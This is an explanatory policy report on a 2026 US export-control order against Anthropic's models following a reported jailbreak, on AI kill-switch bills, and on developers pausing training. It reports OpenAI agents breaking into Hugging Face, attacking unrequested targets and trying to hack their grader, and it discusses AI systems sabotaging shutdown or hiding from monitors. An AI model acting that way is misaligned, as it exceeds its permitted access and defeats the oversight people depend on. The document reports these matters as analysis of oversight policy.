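Export controls are usually public rules. A company looks up its product and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs.

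Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they often precede broader public restrictions. Before the June 2026 order, Commerce had not used one to restrict access to an AI model or to cover every foreign national worldwide.

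Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
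- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** allows the Bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither the regulation nor the statute fits the letter well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Russian intelligence officer and a Canadian programmer. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Bureau some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. In a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the process of interagency review and public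 notice in the same section of the statute, and requested the evidence of a military-intelligence risk.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

A person using Fable 5 over the internet sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer back. The model weights never leave the server, so it is not obvious that Anthropic has exported anything.

Under US law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The word "release" creates a difficulty for Commerce. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which the Bureau said that merely potential access to a technology does not reveal it and so is not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology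 or source code is transferred.

Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the House saw a need for the bill because existing rules had not traditionally covered such access.

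Commerce could answer that access to a model can eventually give away its technology, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make releasing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make releasing a model's answers one.

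Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology broadly enough that some outputs themselves, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. This could justify controlling dangerous answers. But to justify banning every use by every foreigner, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

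A control on the weights alone would have had the firmest legal basis, since the weights are the technology itself. It would have left ordinary users almost unaffected and applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the fault.

A court might have settled the question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, an American legal software company, had been building Fable 5 into its product, and its developers in Canada lost access. It sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion also argued that no existing export classification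 covers access to a model in the cloud.

Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court therefore never decided whether remote access is an export, and Commerce could send another developer a similar letter on the same disputed grounds.

### What stopped and what carried on

The letter's effects were wide among users of the two models but narrow across the field.

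| Activity | Between 12 and 30 June |
|---|---|
| Public use of Fable 5 | Stopped everywhere; resumed on 1 July |
| Partners' use of Mythos 5 | Stopped; resumed for approved US organisations after 26 June |
| Access for Anthropic's foreign employees | Barred without a licence; exempt for Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Internal use by Anthropic's American employees | Outside the licence requirement; Anthropic's statements do not say whether it continued |
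| Other Claude models | Available throughout |
| Competitors' models | Outside the order; OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June |
| Training | Outside the licence requirement; Anthropic trained at least a new safety classifier |

The public record has the least detail on internal deployment and training. In its two statements, Anthropic didn't mention any interruption to its training runs or explain how it kept foreign employees from accessing the models. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, alongside news of the redeployment. This suggests other development continued much as before, although particular projects may have been delayed.

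An order like this could slow development itself only through its effect on foreign staff. Rozenshtein argues that if Commerce kept such a control in place for years, American developers would find it very hard to employ the foreign researchers they depend on. This order lasted 18 days and exempted staff after two weeks, so it was too short to test his argument.

Even the specific ability that alarmed officials may have remained available. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic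 is an interested party, but if its results are right, anyone wanting to repeat Amazon's work could have switched to another model.

### The government's reasons and what changed

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and each implies a different condition for ending it. The letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence and, as Gizmodo noted, did not mention cybersecurity. If diversion was the problem, better customer screening might have solved it.

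In public, the administration talked mostly about the jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon and called the export control a last resort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. On this account, a better filter might have resolved the administration's concern.

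*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports another condition from an official. The model would have to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could have done little to meet that condition.

The company disputed how serious the fault was. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Nobody had yet found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. This need not contradict Sacks, since officials could have approved the model and changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report.

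Three things had changed by 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests for help with code. It had also made commitments to the government, including earlier access to some new models for official testers, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. And the Bureau had re-evaluated the diversion risks, which Lutnick cited when he withdrew the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that he publicly said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He published no test that the models had failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June.

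The new classifier is the easiest of these changes to assess. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also monitors for successful attacks. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think so highly of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why a sudden worldwide ban was necessary. But the government has not published an evaluation that would let outsiders check Anthropic's account.

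### Why it worked so quickly

Lutnick needed only one company to comply. Anthropic held the weights, controlled access to the models and could be fined or prosecuted if it refused. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access. The order was easy to reverse because Anthropic still had the weights.

There is a reasonable case for acting before establishing the facts. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model, and its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If they had failed broadly, attackers could have done serious damage during a long review. The regulators who grounded the 737 MAX also acted first, but they had two crashes as evidence, while Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm.

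The shutdown was worldwide, however, partly because Anthropic did not collect its customers' nationalities. Chamberlain Hrdlicka observes that this decision, made to protect privacy, left Anthropic without a narrower option. A developer that already had this information could have kept serving Americans. The next company to receive such a letter may have it, and the same order would then take a model away from far fewer people.

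The order also affected defenders who were using the models. In an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, security experts complained that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders while rivals were advancing quickly. They described Anthropic's models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and thought Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. The exemption of 26 June partly addressed this complaint, but only for the organisations on the list.

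Commerce could, in principle, send the same letter to every American developer. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. That would still fall well short of halting development, since companies could keep training models and using them internally, at least with American staff, and could restore access for American customers after checking who they were.

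### Who could correct the decision

The Commerce Department imposed the order, negotiated over it and decided when to end it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reported that ordinary export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but an is-informed letter does not require their formal sign-off. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said it reflected the government's own assessment of the risks.

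Congress could ask questions but had no direct part in the decision. In their letter of 18 June, the four House members asked who could restore access, what criteria that person would use, and whether other developers had received similar letters. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick granted the partial exemption. The exemption did not set out general criteria for lifting a control.

The courts were also too slow to matter here. In a separate dispute, Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March for labelling it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had acted illegally, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. At that pace, a full ruling on the June order would have come long after the order ended, though judges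 can provisionally block a government action much sooner.

That dispute also made people suspicious of the government's motives. Commerce had singled out one company while reportedly planning no similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Lin found that the Pentagon had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. Her ruling did not concern the export controls, so it does not establish that Lutnick had the same motive. But because Commerce issued its order privately and published no standard, it had little evidence that it would have treated another developer the same way.

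In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days earlier, in which outside assessors would examine a model and the law would guard against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also concludes that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

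Such a law would need a way to tell a serious fault from a trivial one. Anthropic has begun to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its current proposal would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same things. Regulators would have reason to be cautious about a scale written by the companies it would apply to, but even an imperfect scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June.

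Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed to the president's executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models before release. Companies that decline, he said, now know that the Bureau has "tools at our disposal".

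## Bills that would require AI shutdown switches

The June order relied on an export law that Congress had not written for such orders. Six weeks later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would suit them better, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to both the order and the break-in.

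The bill would probably do less about either than its sponsors suggest. They do not intend it to stop development. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu told CNBC in August, in an interview that his office republished as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). One other bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, and another would pause advanced AI development across the United States.

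### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

A company would have to meet three conditions for the Act to apply:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It exempts companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Lieu said the current text also leaves out open-weight models, which he called a difficult problem because anyone can alter them after release.

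The computing threshold is set in dollars, so its equivalent in FLOP depends on the price of chips. At an illustrative $3 an hour for an H100, and an optimistic speed of 10^15 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is over 100 times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. If cloud prices fell, the same training run would cost less, and some models could drop out of coverage. The Homeland Security Secretary could correct for this, since the Act requires the department to update its definitions every year.

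The revenue condition is ambiguous because it requires a company to have earned $500 million from "such technology" the year before. If that means a particular model, the law would not cover new models such as Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026 and had no revenue in 2025. If it means all of a company's covered systems, a large developer would meet the condition whenever it released a new model. The sponsors presumably want the broader meaning, but a company could argue for the narrower one.

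### The switch and its triggers

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a model's output, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

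None of the required abilities involves stopping a training run. A Secretary might try to order one stopped anyway, because an emergency order "may include" the listed actions, which leaves some room for others. But the definitions refer to a system that someone has already developed at great expense, so they would be hard to apply to a model partway through its first training run.

The Secretary could issue an order after any of four kinds of "covered incident", provided it happened outside structured testing:

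- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which the Act defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

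Only the second of these requires harm. The last is very broad, because a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The main safeguard against a shutdown over something so minor is the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident.

The power is narrow in another respect, because the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but under the text such a risk is only a reason for the company to have graduated measures ready.

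This makes it doubtful that the Act would have covered the problem with Fable 5. The model had done what Amazon's researchers asked and had caused no known harm. The government could have argued that the model had acted against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which is one of the Act's examples of lost control. Anthropic could have replied that the researchers were conducting a test.

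### The order and the appeal

The Homeland Security Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its activity records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, remote data or a site visit. Because the company would keep the weights, it could restore the model later, as Anthropic did in July.

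A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The Act would improve on the June procedure by adding a list of triggers, a report to Congress and a designated court. But it sets no expiry date for an order, no test for lifting it and no deadline for the court. It also gives the right of appeal only to the company that receives the order, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would have to find another legal route.

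### How much the fines would matter

A company that broke the law could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. The larger fine would be about 11% of that daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue.

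A company deciding whether to obey a shutdown order would weigh the fine against the revenue it would lose by switching off that model. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. If the model brought in more than that, the company could defy the order and still take in more than the fines, at least before counting the model's running costs. The fines would therefore deter the largest developers least.

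However, the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a developer that ignored a federal judge's order would face far more serious consequences than a daily fine.

The Act is more lenient about switches that don't work. A "technical defect" is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. As written, this would excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, provided it repaired the switch in time. The Act also doesn't explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, although the department could add this by rule.

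### Whether the Hugging Face incident would have counted

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Act would be hard to apply to the break-in. The Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a test of hacking ability. The Act also applies to companies that offer their technology to others, but the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

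On a narrow reading, the episode was a test that went wrong, so under the Act OpenAI would not have had to report it and the Secretary could not have ordered anything.

A wider reading relies on the Act's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment". Agents that had reached another company's live systems were no longer in one, so the exclusion would not cover what they did there. It might also not matter that the model was unreleased, because the Act covers a system based on its computing cost alone. The condition about offering technology to others applies to the company, and OpenAI was already selling access to other expensive models.

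The wider reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, but the Act also excludes "other structured testing" without defining the phrase or requiring such testing to take place in a controlled environment. A company facing fines of $20 million a day would raise this against the wider reading. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

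Even on the wider reading, an order would have come too late to stop the intrusion, which ended before anyone traced it to OpenAI. The Act might still have helped afterwards by requiring a report within 15 days and letting the government restrict the models during the investigation.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), avoids much of this problem. Its list of "critical safety incidents" includes any loss of control of a frontier model, with no exception for tests. According to the forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, this covers any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly have been reportable under that definition.

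### Bills that reach development itself

The FRONTIER Act is mostly about audits and disclosure, but it would also give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it covers developers that have only begun such training.

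This power would therefore cover training and internal deployment, which the AI Kill Switch Act largely misses. It would also let the government act before an incident. But the government would have to meet a higher standard by showing a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The government might have struggled to show this for the Hugging Face intrusion, even though the company would have had to report it. An order would also stop only one developer's work on a dangerous model, while its competitors carried on.

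Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

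Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. A thousand H100s, each running at 10^15 operations a second, would reach that limit in about four months. The bill would therefore affect projects far smaller than frontier ones, though its limit is ten times the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

Of all the American proposals, this comes closest to a halt, and it relies on one decision by Congress to bring it about. It has three difficulties as a way of stopping the field:

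- **Foreign developers could continue.** The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but Congress cannot order a Chinese company to stop. MIRI's team thought that a purely American pause might last only about six months.
- **The definition may already apply to existing models.** According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and the capacity to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July. If any single criterion were enough, the permanent ban could take in models that companies already sell.
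- **The pause would depend on the agency.** A president who opposed the pause could appoint people willing to write weak rules quickly. One who wanted to prolong it could delay the appointments.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, plans a narrower one. Crowell & Moring report that it would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until federal safeguards are in place. This might leave more ordinary development alone, but regulators would need a way to tell whether a model has that capability.

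### California's earlier attempt

Proposals to require shutdown switches by law predate the incidents of 2026. In 2024 the California legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training and any copies of the model under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to cut off customers.

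SB 1047 was broader than the AI Kill Switch Act in one important way, because its switch had to work during training. But it gave state officials no emergency power like the one in Lieu's bill. Developers would have written their own safety plans, including the conditions for a shutdown, and the state's Attorney General could have sued them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The same criticism applies to the $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill, though the threshold has the advantage of sparing small companies.

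The expert panel that Newsom set up on 18 September 2026 can advise him on kill switches, but a general duty on developers would still need legislation. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring expect him to push for federal safety requirements and independently verified standards.

| Measure | What it would stop | Who would decide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
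| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered model in use, after an incident | Homeland Security Secretary | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | An advanced model, in an emergency | Its developer | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act (emergency power) | One developer's work on, release of or internal use of a model | Commerce Secretary | Under revision in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development in the US, until new rules exist; superintelligence permanently | Congress, then a new agency | In committee in both chambers |
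| California's SB 1047 | A developer's training runs and the models it controls | The developer, under its own plan | Vetoed in 2024 |

### Who should hold the switch

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI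 'Kill Switches'* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

There are good practical reasons to leave the decision with developers, who know their systems best and can act fastest, as OpenAI's 35-second Control Room suggests. Doing so also keeps a powerful tool away from politicians. Jack Clark's suggestion of mandatory switches shows that at least one leading developer would accept a requirement to build one. Anthropic could presumably comply easily, since it has already taken two models offline within hours.

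But a developer that shuts down its best product loses money and customers, so it may hesitate when it should act. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that someone who notices a serious fault in another company's system may need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. It therefore wants governments to be able to shut down several companies' systems at once. Lieu's bill would not quite provide this, since each order must follow an incident and goes to the company responsible.

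Opponents of a government switch worry more about its misuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government is very unlikely to be able to use the switch fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. He also warns that American rules would not bind Chinese developers, and that government control over any information technology raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment.

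The July intrusion supports his point about speed. The prediction about minimum standards is harder to assess. A legal minimum can discourage companies from doing more, but a company that already exceeds the Act's requirements would have little reason to remove its controls.

The argument about foreign competition is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar pause than against Lieu's bill, which does not restrict training. Supporters of Lieu's bill even claim it would help American companies. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, says developers able to shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets. That may be true, but then developers would have a commercial reason to build the switch without a law.

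The risk of abuse is the most serious of Thierer's objections. The three officials all serve the president, and the loss-of-control trigger is broad enough to cover many minor faults. The ruling against the Pentagon over its treatment of Anthropic suggests the risk is real. An administration that wanted to punish a company for criticizing it could look for a minor incident there, although it would have to explain its finding to Congress and defend it in court. The administration did not have to do either at the outset when it used the export-control letter.

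Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier accept that lawmakers want shutdown switches, but warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. Lieu's bill names a decision-maker and lists the actions. It is weakest on when those actions would be justified, because its trigger is very broad and its exclusion for tests is uncertain. A short deadline for an outside body to confirm or cancel each order would limit abuse without slowing the first response.

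Foreign governments also have reason for concern. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico report republished by Lieu's office, notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. An Act with that name would make their job harder, because a foreign hospital or bank might reasonably ask whether an official in Washington could turn off the model it relied on.

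Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". OpenAI's agents had got into another company's computers, but people could still stop them. Monitoring would also have been more useful than a switch in July, because the delay was in finding the source. The two measures work better together, since someone who detects a dangerous agent still needs a way to stop it.

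### The harm a shutdown can do

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt most such software. However, a small medical company that built its product on a large developer's model would lose its service if the government switched off that model, even if the company's own product was working properly.

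Revenue gives a rough sense of how much customers could lose in a shutdown. If they pay Anthropic $178 million a day, they presumably value its services at least that highly. If the government shut down everything the company sells and customers had nothing to switch to, they would lose $100 million worth of service in under 14 hours, the same amount of damage that would justify an order under the Act. The loss from shutting down one model would usually be smaller, because many customers could switch to an older version or a competitor. It could also be larger for a hospital or power company whose staff no longer knew how to do the work by hand.

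The Act only partly deals with this problem. The department must consider backups for dependent operations and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. The Secretary's orders must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the text does not explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the damage that the shutdown itself would do. Users would get notice only "to the extent practicable", so in an emergency they might not be told until after the service had stopped.

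A better rule would treat a service that depends on an AI model somewhat like a chemical plant, with a planned sequence for reaching a safe state. The developer could keep an earlier model ready, and critical customers could practise switching to it. The government could then order a shutdown with less fear of the consequences. This would not work for every fault, since the earlier model may share the weakness. Keeping it ready also costs money.

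Giella also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidelines for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. An organisation could then cut off one misbehaving agent without stopping everyone else from using the model.

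### Prospects after the midterm elections

By the start of December 2026, none of these federal bills had become law. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that there was almost no chance of action before the November elections. Lieu still hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress took over on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast, but in late November it remained with the House Homeland Security Committee. Any bill that does not pass by 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

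The next Congress is likely to be friendlier to these bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in the House Democratic leadership, and Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte.

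Public opinion is also favourable, although polls measure support for different things. Lieu's office cites a survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. In a Politico poll that Klaassen and Frazier mention, half of American adults thought development should be paused. Lieu's bill responds to the first result, but it would do nothing for people who want a pause.

President Trump is the main obstacle to these bills. He promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that his administration has opposed binding AI safety rules. Even with every Democratic senator's support, a bill would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most legislation requires. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER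 Act have some Republican support, while the Sanders-Casar pause would be much less likely to become law.

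## Developers who paused their own training and releases

The shutdown bills are still pending, so the decision to stop a frontier training run lies almost entirely with the developer. The developer knows its own systems best, can save a partly trained model and resume later, and does not need a court order or an agreement with a foreign government.

A company that pauses alone bears the whole commercial cost but removes only its own share of the risk. If five developers each add the same small risk of a catastrophe and one stops, the total risk falls by about a fifth. It falls by less, and could even rise, if that company's customers and researchers then move to a less careful rival.

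### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. The policy included an unconditional promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place, until version 3.0 dropped it on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

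The reason was competition. A careful developer that stops while close rivals carry on may lose its place at the frontier to companies with weaker safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but the new condition could excuse Anthropic most of the time from pausing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

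In June Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for AI developers to slow or pause development together. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that companies would also need agreed thresholds for what counts as too fast, and a body with the authority to call a pause. None of this existed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American he did not think Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down.

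OpenAI argued instead that week that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Within three months, both companies had paused some of their own work without waiting for governments or each other.

### The pauses of July and August

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted the first of these pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The economic damage was minimal. Because the model was unreleased, only OpenAI could stop further work with it.

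OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each type of job and let some resume under new controls.

A separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave OpenAI time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while it used smaller runs and evaluations to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour. OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment first, but it did not specify in its August account how much would be enough.

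Many jobs involving Astra also stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. That order was sensible because a pause does little for safety if it also stops the research meant to end it.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing individual jobs. Its monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous job could therefore run for an hour after detection, in addition to the time it ran before detection.

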